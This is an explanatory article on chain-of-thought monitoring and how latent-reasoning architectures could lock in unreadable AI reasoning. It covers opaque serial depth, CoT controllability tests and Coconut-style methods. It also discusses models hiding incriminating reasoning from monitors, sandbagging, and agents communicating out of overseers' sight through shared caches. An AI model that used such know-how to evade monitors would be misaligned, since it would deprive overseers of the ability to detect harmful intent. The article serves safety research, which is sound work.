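# Architectural lock-in and the loss of readable reasoning in AI models

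## How language models reason in writing, and why that could end

The strongest language models of 2026 work through hard problems in writing. Before answering or acting, they write text for themselves, sometimes pages of it, including plans, partial results, checks and changes of course. Researchers call this text the chain of thought (CoT). Most of it is in ordinary language, so people and other AI models can read it for signs that the model is about to do something harmful. Engineers adopted written reasoning because it made models better at hard tasks, and its usefulness for monitoring was accidental.

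Some newer designs do part of their reasoning in internal numbers that nobody can yet read reliably, usually to save computation or raise performance. The worry about architectural lock-in is that competing developers could adopt such designs for small gains and then be unable to return to readable reasoning. In the economics of technology, lock-in means that leaving a chosen technology costs more than any single user or firm will pay, even if a better one exists.

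### Tokens, layers and the written loop

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a long list of numbers that passes through a stack of layers. Each layer applies its own mathematical operations to the list, mixes in information from the lists of earlier tokens, and passes the result to the next layer. The list a layer passes on is called a hidden state, or activations. The model uses the last hidden state to calculate a probability for each token in its vocabulary, and the software around the model picks one. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass, and it produces one token.

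The software then adds the new token to the end of the text, and the longer text becomes the input for the next forward pass. A model writes a paragraph by repeating this loop a hundred times or more.

A model has a set number of layers, so one forward pass leaves room for only so many steps that build on one another. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, trace the routes that information can take through a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all frontier models. Within a pass, results move only upwards, from earlier layers to later ones. A result from a high layer can get back down to a low layer in one way: the model writes a token, and a later pass reads it. Any long enough chain of dependent steps therefore has to come out into the text at some point. (The longest chain that a model can run without passing through anything readable is its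 opaque serial depth.)

To multiply 47 × 86 on paper, one would calculate 47 × 80 = 3,760 and 47 × 6 = 282, then add them to get 4,042. If a model has to answer at once, one digit per token, it must first produce the 4, which is a 4 only because adding 282 carries 3,760 past 4,000. The first pass through the model's layers therefore has to calculate both partial products and add them. If the model may write "3,760" and "282" first, later passes can read them as input, and no single pass has to do much. Today's models can multiply numbers this small without writing out the steps, but the work grows with the length of the numbers. Multiplying two four-digit numbers this way requires calculating, storing and adding sixteen products of single digits.

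*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) studies that four-digit case in small models. According to UChicago News' *Why can't powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?*, models with two to twelve layers got less than 1% of the answers right after ordinary training. A model that had practised with written steps, which the researchers then removed a few at a time, got 100%. The researchers could decode running sums from this model's hidden states, but not from those of the ordinary models. A two-layer model also reached 99% once they added a training objective that made it keep track of the running sums.

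Two layers were enough, so a shortage of layers can't explain the failures. Ordinary training had never taught the models to keep partial results. The experiment shows that a model has to keep these results somewhere, but that text is only one of the places it can use. The failure also doesn't carry over to frontier models. In *LLM Mental Math*, an informal test updated in June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 each got all 35 multiplications right, including products of two nine-digit numbers. Right answers alone, however, don't show whether a model worked them out in text or in its layers.

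### Training on final results

Written reasoning began as a prompting technique. In 2021 and 2022, researchers found that models did better on hard questions when asked to write out their reasoning. Developers later trained models to do this, and the resulting models are called reasoning models. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first widely known example.

Developers use reinforcement learning, a method that makes behaviour more likely when it earns a reward, to train language models to reason in writing. The model gets a problem with a checkable result, such as a mathematics question with a known answer or a programming task with tests. It writes a chain of thought and then an answer, and repeats this many times. In the pure form of this method, a grading program checks only the answer, not the reasoning. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine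 what its layers do, so that the kinds of text that led to right answers become more probable.

Developers train a model's visible answers to look helpful and harmless, and this training also shapes the explanations an ordinary chatbot gives on request. A reasoning model's chain of thought has mostly escaped this pressure. Korbak and colleagues point out that training shapes it much as it shapes hidden states, only through its contribution to the final result. This matters a good deal for oversight, because the chain of thought can contain things that training has taught the model to keep out of its answers, including an intent to misbehave.

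The text mostly stays in readable English, even though nobody rewards models for keeping it that way. The usual explanation, which Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* repeats, is that models first learn to predict huge amounts of human writing, and doing that well requires using words roughly as people do. Reinforcement learning starts from those habits and has mostly left them in place so far.

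A CoT monitor is an automated system that reads a model's chain of thought, along with other relevant information, and flags anything suspicious. The developer can then block the action, substitute a safer one or send the case to a person. The monitor is often a language model itself. Early work mostly used a weaker model than the one being monitored. *What is neuralese?*, an explainer for lay readers, says this is because people have tested the weaker model thoroughly or because it is too limited to plot against them. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes language-model monitors as now common. Different monitors read an AI agent's actions, its chain of thought or both.

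A model's monitorability is how well an overseer can detect particular properties of its behaviour from the available evidence. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that reading a model's reasoning can be far more effective than watching its actions and outputs alone. This is partly because the reasoning can be blunt. Researchers have found phrases such as "Let's hack" and "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to" in the reasoning of misbehaving models.

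### The 2025 position paper

In July 2025 Korbak and colleagues turned these observations into a position paper. Its 41 authors included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the UK AISI, who wrote as individuals rather than for their employers. Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever endorsed it. Researchers at rival laboratories rarely sign anything together, and people have kept returning to the paper in later disputes.

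The paper gives two reasons to expect a chain of thought to be monitorable. The first, necessity, is that on a hard enough task a transformer has to use its written text as working memory, as the multiplication example illustrates. By default, people can understand that text. The most severe risks probably involve hard tasks. A model planning a sophisticated cyberattack, or trying to copy its own weights out of a company's servers unnoticed, would have a lot to work out, and some of that work would have to appear in writing.

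The other ground is propensity, meaning that models tend to write their reasoning down even when they don't need to. This is an observation about current models, and no theory implies that it must continue. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk on the paper, Korbak (2025) added that models often fail to keep a piece of information out of their chain of thought even when instructed to.

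A model's need to reason in writing is a firmer basis for monitoring than its habit of doing so, but it guarantees only that some of the reasoning appears in the text. The incriminating part could still stay in the hidden states while the text looks innocent. The paper acknowledges this, and it leaves open whether the worst harms require difficult reasoning, especially once people routinely trust AI systems with high-stakes work. It also does not establish how much of the success of monitoring so far came from need and how much from habit.

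Four developments, in their account, could make chains of thought harder to monitor:

- **More reinforcement learning.** If only results count, nothing rewards legible English. Earlier experiments had already found that models trained on outcomes can drift away from it.
- **Direct training on the reasoning.** A developer may reward a chain of thought for being short, tidy or inoffensive. The text may then reflect less faithfully how the model reaches its decisions.
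- **Indirect pressure.** The same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so training the answers to please people can spill over into the reasoning. A subtler version arises when developers use a monitor to find and repair loopholes in their training tasks. Over several training runs, the misbehaviour that survives may be the kind that the monitor misses.
- **New architectures.** Some designs let a model take many more steps in its hidden states before it writes anything. Such a model might not need to put any of its thoughts into words.

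The first three weaken a model's habit of writing its reasoning clearly, while the fourth removes the need to write it down. A model that can do long chains of steps internally no longer needs written text as working memory. In the talk, Korbak called the fourth "probably most worrying".

The paper's advice to developers is mild by comparison. It recommends that they develop good evaluations of monitorability, publish the results in system cards (the documents that accompany a new model), and weigh the scores when deciding what to train and release. For instance, a developer whose model became less monitorable during training might go back to an earlier saved version. A developer considering an architecture without a monitorable chain of thought might think about whether to proceed, and document the decision if it released the model. The paper does not rule out such an architecture. It also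 accepts that a small loss of monitorability could be acceptable if training on the reasoning made a model much better behaved. It takes no position on whether developers should show chains of thought to the public, because publicity could push companies to clean up the text.

The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, goes a little further on design, advising developers, all else equal, to prefer architectures that need a chain of thought for long reasoning until other methods give similar insight. For example, a developer might choose not to adopt a change that makes a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much less legible. The brief adds that other considerations may override this advice.

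Taylor and colleagues reported on 2 December 2026 that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening in the AISI's tests of new models, some faster than the institute had expected. In the OpenAI study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable. Architecture is one of several causes they identify. Better pretraining also lets a model do more without writing, and reinforcement learning can make it better at controlling what it writes.

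### The argument for lock-in

The position paper calls monitorability fragile. The lock-in argument is bolder, because it predicts that developers will give readable reasoning up and will not get it back. It has four premises:

1. Readable reasoning gives oversight that nothing else yet replaces.
2. Designs that move reasoning out of text bring gains in cost or performance.
3. Competing developers will take even a small gain.
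4. The change is hard to reverse.

If all four hold, small gains could end readable reasoning for good.

Interpretability, the attempt to read a model's hidden states directly, is the obvious candidate to replace readable reasoning under the first premise. But the Frontier Model Forum judged in January 2026 that it did not yet give comparable insight.

The second premise rests on the inefficiency of reasoning in writing. A model has to run through all its layers again for every token of reasoning, and a single word carries far less information than a hidden state. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future...* (Kahn, 2026) describes the looped transformer, the alternative that set off the argument in September 2026. A looped transformer sends its hidden states through the same block of layers several times without writing anything in between. OpenAI used the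 technique for part of GPT-6 Astra. Companies that buy AI services had been complaining about their bills, so there was already demand for a cheaper way to reason.

The third involves competition. Several experts who spoke to Kahn worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about the precedent, which they expected other companies to follow and extend. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and a co-author of the position paper, wrote that "even if OpenAI doesn't go further", others might. Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and another co-author, has also warned against a race toward AI that can't be monitored.

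No developer has to decide to abandon readable reasoning for this to happen. *What is neuralese?* describes a series of steps, each fairly reasonable by itself and each within the letter of earlier commitments, that together remove the safeguard. ("Neuralese" is the informal name for reasoning that runs through many steps in hidden states with no readable text between them.)

The fourth premise, that the trade would be permanent or close to it, makes this an argument about lock-in. The other three premises alone describe a bad trade that a developer could undo with its next model. Undoing it could become difficult if a company that went back to text fell behind rivals that did not, or if training methods, software and chips had by then been adapted to the new designs.

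## Measuring how much a model can reason without writing

In the position paper, monitoring depends on a model's need to write out its reasoning and on its habit of doing so, and researchers have tried to measure both. Two measures relate to the need. Opaque serial depth, the longest chain of steps with nothing readable in it, is a property of a model's design, while no-CoT capability is how well a trained model performs when it must answer without writing any reasoning. CoT controllability, which relates to the habit, is how well a model can change the form or content of its chain of thought when told to.

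### Counting steps instead of layers

The number of layers is an imprecise measure of how far a model can get in one forward pass. Engineers don't agree on what counts as a layer (some would include the small operations that rescale numbers between the larger ones), and an attention layer takes more steps in sequence than a simple linear one. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, Google DeepMind, 2026) avoids these problems by breaking the whole model into elementary operations.

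The idea of a circuit comes from complexity theory, the study of how much computing different problems require. In a circuit, numbers travel along wires into gates. Each gate either combines two numbers (by adding them, multiplying them or taking the larger, for example) or applies a simple function to one number. The wires never form a loop. The depth of the circuit is the number of gates on its longest path from input to output. Gates that sit side by side work at the same time, so depth measures how long the calculation has to take, however many processors one has. Adding eight numbers requires seven additions but has a depth of only three, because one can add the numbers in pairs, then add those sums in pairs, then add the last two sums. Adding n numbers this way has a depth of log₂ n, rounded up.

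For a network f with S parameters, the definition is:

Depth(f) = the minimum, over all circuits C that compute f, of the longest path in C,

where the number of gates in C may grow no faster than a polynomial in S. Taking the minimum keeps a wasteful implementation from passing for deep reasoning. The limit on size excludes a giant lookup table with the right output for every possible input, which could make a very long computation look shallow.

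The definition of opaque serial depth treats all the forward passes that produce a text as one large circuit, with certain nodes marked as interpretable. The overall inputs and outputs are always interpretable, and in an ordinary language model every token is too. Each interpretable node u is a function f_u of the nearest interpretable nodes before it. Opaque serial depth is the largest Depth(f_u) in the circuit.

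Finding the shallowest circuit for a real network is probably intractable, so published depths are upper bounds. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated bounds by hand for Google's open Gemma 3 models. These range from 4,490 for the smallest model, which has 26 layers, to 11,662 for the largest, which has 62. Their software calculates bounds in seconds, but they are about 28% higher than those calculated by hand.

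### Why attention doesn't help

Attention lets a model use information from earlier tokens while it processes a later one. This might seem to offer a way around the limit, because a long text produces thousands of hidden states, and reasoning could perhaps build up from one position to the next.

In an ordinary transformer, the longest chain of reasoning steps a model can complete without writing can't keep growing as the text gets longer, because attention in one layer reads what the layer below produced at other positions. In a three-layer model, for example, something that layer 1 works out at the fifth token can reach layer 2 at the ninth token, and then layer 3 at the twentieth. Layer 3 is the last layer, so only a written token can carry the result further. Each move to a later token also moves up a layer, so this path is no longer than one that goes through all three layers at a single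 token.

Attention adds a little depth because it sums contributions from all T positions in the text, which takes about log₂ T steps. Doubling the length of the text adds 8 to the smallest Gemma model's depth of more than 4,000. For a transformer with L layers and hidden states of D numbers, the depth grows as L(log T + log D). If the model feeds hidden states back to itself for K passes without writing anything readable, the depth grows as KL(log T + log D).

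### An 80-layer model, three ways

A forward pass through a model with 80 layers takes 80 layer steps. If a developer runs 20 of those layers four times and the other 60 once, the pass takes 60 + 80 = 140 steps, or 1.75 times as many. If the developer instead runs the whole stack 1,000 times before the model writes a word, feeding the last hidden state back in each time, the chain is 80,000 steps long.

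These are layer steps, but the formal definition counts gates. Under Redwood Research's approximate conversion formula, each layer of a standard transformer counts as about 4⌈log₂ D⌉ + ⌈log₂ T⌉ + 17 gates, where D is the number of values in a hidden state, T is the number of tokens in the text, and the brackets mean rounding up. If D is 8,192 and T is 131,072, each layer counts as 52 + 17 + 17 = 86 gates.

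| Design | Layer steps | Approximate circuit depth | Relative to the ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 layers, each run once | 80 | 6,880 | 1 |
| 20 of the layers run four times | 140 | 12,040 | 1.75 |
| Hidden state fed back for 1,000 steps | 80,000 | 6,880,000 | 1,000 |

The ratios hold because every layer in the example has the same depth. Real layers vary a little. In Redwood's count for the smallest Gemma 3 model, a layer that attends to the whole text has a depth of 79, and one that attends only to nearby tokens has a depth of 73. Choosing the output token adds another 32, counted once. More importantly, all the figures are upper bounds. A cleverer circuit might compute the looped model in fewer steps, and nobody can show that its true minimum depth is 1.75 times that of the ordinary model.

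Redwood found no open-weight reasoning model with a depth above 17,000. It estimates that the depth of ordinary designs would grow by about 22% a year if training compute kept growing fivefold a year. At that rate, the looped model in the table is almost three years ahead, and the model that feeds back its hidden state is more than thirty years ahead.

### What counts as readable

The measurement depends on which nodes one marks as interpretable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues admit that this takes judgement and suggest two ways to decide. One is to test whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the node alone. The other is to look at what training optimised the node to do, since a node that learned to imitate human writing probably still means roughly what it appears to mean.

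Redwood Research turned the latter approach into a rule, first in September 2026 and then in a paper that November. For a token to count as readable:

- the model must have learned to produce it by imitating material that people can understand, including code and images;
- developers must not have added new outputs with no such origin;
- developers must not have changed the model so that it treats the tokens as some other kind of data, such as a code for its own hidden states.

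Training must also not pass error signals from later steps back through the token, the way it passes them between layers. Redwood calls this measure NLS depth, short for "natural-language-rooted node"-separated depth. A developer can work it out from the design and the training recipe before training starts, and can still easily choose something else at that point.

The measure doesn't detect when ordinary training makes the text less readable. If reinforcement learning turns a model's reasoning into gibberish, its NLS depth stays the same. Redwood chose this deliberately, because a test of legibility could only be run on the finished model and would give developers an incentive to train the reasoning to look like clean English. A low depth therefore means that long reasoning has to go through the text, but not that anyone can follow it.

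In some designs, the model's next input is a weighted blend of several possible next words instead of a single word. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would still count the blend as interpretable, since it consists of ordinary words and training hasn't changed. Redwood counts it as opaque, because the model wasn't trained on such blends when it learned from human text. For a chain of 1,000 steps, the two resulting measures of how much the model can reason without writing differ by a factor of about 1,000.

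The choice of gates matters less, but it makes raw depth figures hard to compare. Redwood lets a gate compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, which allows more computation per gate than DeepMind's rule does. Its bound for the smallest Gemma 3 model is therefore 1,954, compared with DeepMind's 4,490. Redwood wants companies to disclose their models' depth. To make these disclosures comparable, it suggests expressing depth as a multiple of a public model's depth, calculated the same way.

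The rule also gives a misleading result for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight Chinese model. Every layer repeats a balancing calculation many times, which adds about 12,200 to the model's measured depth. Each calculation handles only 16 numbers and uses nothing the model has learned, so it can't be doing any reasoning that would be a concern. Redwood calls this a flaw in its definition.

### What depth leaves out

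Depth doesn't measure how much computation runs in parallel. Developers can make a model much larger by widening its layers, or by using a mixture of experts, where each layer has many alternative blocks but only a few run for any token. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated a depth of 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model with 91 billion parameters, compared with 11,268 for a Gemma model with 12 billion. They conclude that mixtures of experts probably have lower depth. The comparison is rough because the mixture-of-experts model had 28 layers and was measured on 512 tokens, while the Gemma model had 48 layers and was measured on 128,000.

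The omission matters more when many agents work together. Models store intermediate results about earlier tokens to avoid recalculating them. Redwood Research warns in *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) that agents could share parts of these stores and so communicate without words. Their depth would hardly rise, because reading another agent's store works much like attention, with information moving sideways and up a layer. A thousand agents could pool their work this way. Redwood suggests also tracking the total computing done by any group of models that exchange information without readable text.

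### What extra steps make possible

Complexity theory gives some grounds for caring more about depth than about width. TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve however long the input gets, provided the number of gates grows no faster than a polynomial in the input length. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results put transformers that write no chain of thought inside TC⁰.

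Some simple tasks probably lie outside it. One is to track where each of five cups ends up after a long series of shuffles. This task belongs to a family called regular languages, which a machine with a fixed number of internal states can handle by reading its input once. Another is to decide whether any path connects two points in a network. These limits are not certain because the proofs assume that certain classes of problems differ, which most theorists believe but nobody has proved.

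Writing changes this. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much an idealised transformer gains from writing, for an input of length n:

- With a number of written steps proportional to log n (ten or so for a thousand symbols), it gains little or nothing.
- With a number proportional to n, it can recognise every regular language, cups included.
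- With a number that grows as a polynomial in n, it can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time.

Looping a model's layers gives it some of the power it would gain from writing out its reasoning. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) prove that a transformer can recognise regular languages and find paths in networks if it repeats a block of layers about log n times, where n is the length of the input. To find paths, the model starts with the pairs of points connected by a single link. Each round of looping doubles the maximum length of the paths it can find, to two links, then four, then eight, so even long paths take few rounds. Getting the same power by widening a model of fixed depth would probably require its width to grow faster than any polynomial in n.

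They also tested this on a version of the cups task, training ordinary transformers of various sizes on 100 million sequences. Doubling the sequence length a model could handle took 4.8 more layers, while doubling the model's width let it handle only about 7 more symbols.

The same theorems weaken the claim that a model needs to write, because they depend on inputs growing without limit, and real inputs don't. By the paper's formulas, an ordinary 80-layer transformer could track the cups through at least 220,000 shuffles without writing anything. It could also find paths among at least a billion points, although the proof requires n³ blank tokens of working space for n points, which is a million tokens for a network of only 100 points. In practice, a model would reach the limit of its text window long before it needed more layers.

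Theorists strongly believe that neither fixed depth nor a logarithmic number of loops is enough to solve every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the problems believed to be out of reach include planning a series of actions whose results are partly random. A scheming model would have to do something similar. But the theorems concern worst cases, and a model might plan well enough with shortcuts. Where the theorems show that a model can solve a problem, they show only that suitable weights exist. Training may not find those weights, as happened with Bai and colleagues' multiplication models.

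### Making a model answer at once

A more direct test of a finished model is to make it answer without writing out its reasoning. In *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt gave models easy mathematics problems and required an immediate answer. He estimated their time horizon, a measure from the AI evaluation group METR of the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. Without chain of thought (CoT), Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and the best models' horizon had been doubling about every nine months.

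Greenblatt had no human timings and so asked Opus 4.5 to estimate how long a typical entrant in the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, would need for each problem. If the estimates are all too high or too low by the same factor, the 3.5-minute figure is wrong but the growth rate is unaffected. The figure is also a year old. The Stack quotes the UK's AI minister as saying since then that GPT-6 Astra can solve "significantly harder problems without showing its reasoning".

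Switching off a model's reasoning mode isn't enough to test how much it can reason without writing. With that mode off but a Python tool available, Opus 4.5 wrote its reasoning in long code comments.

*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that models performed better when given the same meaningless string of filler tokens for every question. The strings that worked best differed between models. The extra tokens give a model more positions to compute in but leave its opaque serial depth almost unchanged. In theory, a fixed-depth transformer stays within TC⁰ even with a polynomial amount of such padding. In practice, a no-CoT test can detect a gain that a measure of depth misses, though nobody yet knows what the models compute over the filler.

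Redwood Research lists further difficulties. A model may not use its full ability when it has to answer immediately, or it may underperform deliberately. Training it on similar problems first would bring out more of its ability, but could also teach it new abilities. Unlike depth, a model's capability without chain of thought is unknown until the model has been trained.

A rising score doesn't by itself indicate a change of architecture, since better models can do more reasoning without writing in any design. Redwood's approach is to compare the rise with the model's overall improvement and look for designs that raise no-CoT capability disproportionately. Even then, a model that can solve a problem without writing may still write out its reasoning.

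### Following instructions about the reasoning

A monitor can also fail on a model that writes plenty, if the model can control what its reasoning says. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* introduced CoT-Control, a test of this ability. Each of its more than 13,000 tasks combines a problem from an existing benchmark in science, general knowledge, tool use or programming with one instruction about the reasoning. For example, the model may be told to think only in lower-case letters, avoid certain words that the problem naturally calls for, or end every sentence with a given word. The score is the share of chains of thought that follow the instruction.

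All 13 models did badly, with frontier models scoring between 0.1% and 15.4%. The models often remarked in their reasoning that they were breaking the rule but kept breaking it, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the low scores. Among open-weight models, the larger ones did somewhat better, though the gain tapered off at the largest sizes. Longer reasoning and reinforcement learning both lowered scores, and one small model's score fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised scores slightly. Software that searched for better prompts also raised scores, but most of the gains disappeared on new kinds of instruction.

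Part of the effect of length may arise simply because more sentences give a model more chances to slip. A model that obeys a rule in 99% of its sentences, independently each time, would get through 100 sentences without a slip 37% of the time, and through 500 less than 1% of the time. A model with something to hide might not need such consistency, since leaving out one incriminating sentence could be enough. But it might have to do so without any instruction and while working on something difficult, which CoT-Control doesn't test. OpenAI's researchers call their tasks practical proxies and accept that these may overestimate or underestimate the ability that matters.

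They also said they didn't know why the scores were low or whether that would last, and they proposed using the test as an early warning. Six months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that Astra controls its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

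## Reasoning in vectors or compressed tokens instead of words

In December 2024, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues at Meta published *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*. It introduced Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", a method that lets a model reason without writing out its chain of thought. Much of the later work on latent reasoning builds on Coconut or treats it as the method to beat.

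### How Coconut works

After an ordinary model generates a token, it looks up the token's embedding, a fixed list of numbers, and uses it as input to the next pass. Coconut skips the token and feeds the last hidden state back in as the next input. A hidden state used this way is called a continuous thought. The layers don't need to change, because hidden states and embeddings are lists of the same length. A marker after the question switches the model into this mode, and another switches it back to words for the answer.

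The researchers used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and gave it six continuous thoughts per question. They also trained a classifier to decide when to stop, but a fixed number worked about as well. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers, so six thoughts and the pass that starts the answer take seven passes in a row, or 84 layer steps, with nothing readable in between. An ordinary 80-layer model runs about as many layer steps for every token it writes.

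The difficulty is in the training, since nobody can supply correct continuous thoughts for the model to imitate. Hao and colleagues start from written solutions and remove them a step at a time. One problem in the arithmetic data asks how long someone spends on three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each. Training on it goes roughly like this:

1. The model learns to write "10 × 3 = 30", "5 × 8 = 40", "30 + 40 = 70" and the answer.
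2. Two continuous thoughts replace "10 × 3 = 30", and the model learns to write the rest.
3. Two more thoughts replace "5 × 8 = 40".
4. Six thoughts now stand in for all three steps, and the model writes only the answer.

Training scores the model only on the text that remains, so it rewards thoughts that make that text easier to predict, whether or not they resemble the steps they replaced. The method is slow to train because n thoughts require n + 1 sequential passes. Ordinary training can process all the tokens of a written solution in one parallel pass because they are known in advance.

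The method fails without the gradual removal. A model trained with six thoughts from the start got 14.4% of the arithmetic problems right, slightly worse than a model trained without any reasoning.

### Where it lost and where it won

Meta tested Coconut on three sets of problems. GSM8k contains school arithmetic word problems. ProntoQA requires chains of logic about invented categories ("every yumpus is a rempus"). ProsQA, which the researchers built for this paper, uses the same kind of statements but arranges them in a branching network with many dead ends, so the model has to search for a path. The figures in brackets are the average number of tokens and continuous thoughts the model produced, including the answer.

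| Training of GPT-2 | GSM8k | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 42.9% (25.0) | 98.8% (92.5) | 77.5% (49.4) |
| Coconut | 34.1% (8.2) | 99.8% (9.0) | 97.0% (14.2) |
| Same gradual removal, no thoughts added | 21.6% (2.3) | 99.9% (3.0) | 95.5% (8.2) |
| Questions and answers only | 16.5% (2.2) | 93.8% (3.0) | 76.7% (8.2) |

On arithmetic, Coconut scored almost 9 percentage points lower than the model that reasoned in words, but took a third as many steps. On ProsQA, it scored almost 20 points higher. The model that reasoned in words often went wrong there by inventing a link that wasn't in the question, or by following a real path to the wrong place.

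Hao and colleagues explain the ProsQA result by saying that one continuous thought can hold several candidate paths. In one of their examples, Alex belongs to four categories: lempus, sterpus, zhorpus and grimpus. A model that reasons in words has to name one of them next and drops the others unless it goes back. A vector can be a weighted sum of the vectors for all four. When the next pass reads the sum, attention can match each part against the statements in the question and add up whatever follows from each. The next thought then holds all the categories that those four belong to. This is breadth-first search, which explores every branch one level at a time.

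To look for this, the researchers interrupted the model and made it continue in words. After one thought, it gave lempus the highest probability, 33%. After two, it gave 87% to rorpus, which is reached through grimpus, not lempus. Its initial preference for lempus hadn't ruled out the alternatives.

*Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (Butt, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) summarises a proof that a two-layer transformer with continuous thoughts can decide in about n steps whether a path connects two points in a network of n points. The corresponding result for written tokens is about n² steps. Small models trained on the task learned to hold several paths at once.

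But the ProsQA result probably doesn't depend on any of this. In the third row of the table, a model with no continuous thoughts reached 95.5%, so the gradual removal of written steps accounts for nearly the whole gain. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) tested this directly in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* by retraining latent reasoning models and cutting their reasoning short. On both logic tests, the models almost always gave the same answer with no continuous thoughts as with all of them. Models that reasoned in words needed between 47% and 98% of their steps to reach their final answer.

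The researchers then trained models that could answer immediately, after reasoning in words, or after reasoning in continuous thoughts, so that all three modes learned from the same data. On the logic tests, Coconut's continuous thoughts brought no improvement over answering immediately, and those of CODI, a later method, changed accuracy by at most 0.4 points. The models may still do some kind of search while they read the question, but they don't need the continuous thoughts for it. With a larger base model, Meta's 1-billion-parameter Llama, written reasoning also reached 95.2% on ProsQA, compared with 97.6% for Coconut.

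*The Weight of Silence* (2026) found much the same in a chess model trained with a Coconut-like curriculum and then with reinforcement learning. Removing the model's thoughts reduced performance only slightly. Experiments, including replacing the thoughts with zeros, gave no sign that the model relied on their content before or after the reinforcement learning.

On arithmetic, by contrast, the latent thoughts raised accuracy from 21.6% to 34.1%, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe's models did need them. Arithmetic is also where written reasoning remained more accurate than latent reasoning.

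### Successors, and how far they have scaled

*CODI* (Shen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) replaced the curriculum with a form of self-teaching, in which one model learns two tasks together. As the teacher, it writes out the steps and then the answer. As the student, it produces six continuous thoughts and then the answer. Training also pulls the student's hidden states in every layer towards the teacher's at one position, the colon in "The answer is:". By that point, the teacher's hidden states reflect the results of the written steps, and the student has to reach similar states without writing the steps out.

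With GPT-2, CODI scored 43.7% on GSM8k, about the same as written reasoning (44.1%). With the 1-billion-parameter Llama, it scored 55.6%, compared with 61.6% for written reasoning, so replacing words reduced accuracy more in the larger model. Counting its two markers, CODI's reasoning was 3.1 times shorter than bare equations and 7.8 times shorter than full sentences.

Coconut has been hard to reproduce at this size. Its published GSM8k scores with the same Llama model are 21%, 36% and 45%.

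Reinforcement learning had done so much for written reasoning that it was the obvious next method to try. But it requires a probability for each step, and hidden states, unlike tokens, don't come with one. In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via a Surrogate Policy*, You, Liu and colleagues (2026) run each step several times with random parts of the network switched off, fit a bell curve to the results, and use it to score the thought that actually occurred. They also let the model choose how many thoughts to use, up to 12.

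For CODI on the 1-billion-parameter Llama, single-attempt accuracy barely changed, from 55.22% to 55.27%, but the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts rose from 67.5% to 70.3%. You et al. also report beating written reasoning on GSM8k by 1.17 points, which implies a written baseline of about 54%. Other groups got 59% to 62% from the same Llama model when they trained it on written equations, so the reported advantage is probably due more to a weak baseline than to a better method.

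Nearly all these arithmetic results come from one unusual set of training data. GPT-4 generated its roughly 385,000 problems, which resemble those in GSM8k, and the solutions are about 25 tokens long and contain only equations. Yerram, He and Choi (2026) found in *Training Continuous Chain of Thought Models* that more than half of the problems reduce to 100 structures. When they held some structures back from training, CODI scored 13.8% on four-step problems with unfamiliar structures.

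Yerram and colleagues then moved to MATH, a harder set of mathematics problems, and trained the models on their own written solutions, which were hundreds of tokens long. Accuracy fell sharply with both latent methods they tried. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters got 52.8% with written reasoning and at best 14.5% with CODI, and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model got 23.8% and 9.9%, respectively. Raising the number of continuous thoughts from 10 to 20 made both models slightly worse. They note that these models are small, but the earlier successes came from models no larger.

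The few comparisons on larger models have mixed results. *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (2026) tested models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and reports that Coconut and a related method improved up to 3 billion and then levelled off, while its own method, which uses discrete codes, kept improving. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) describes its tests on models of up to 8 billion parameters as "large-scale", which suggests how much smaller the models in this field are than frontier models.

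Butt and colleagues also trained models of up to 8 billion parameters, using a milder form of continuous reasoning. Their models feed back a blend of possible next words, weighted by probability, instead of the raw hidden state. They add random noise to the blend so that reinforcement learning has different attempts to compare. The training needs no written solutions, and the reasoning can run to hundreds of steps. Google DeepMind's researchers would count such blends as readable, but Redwood Research wouldn't.

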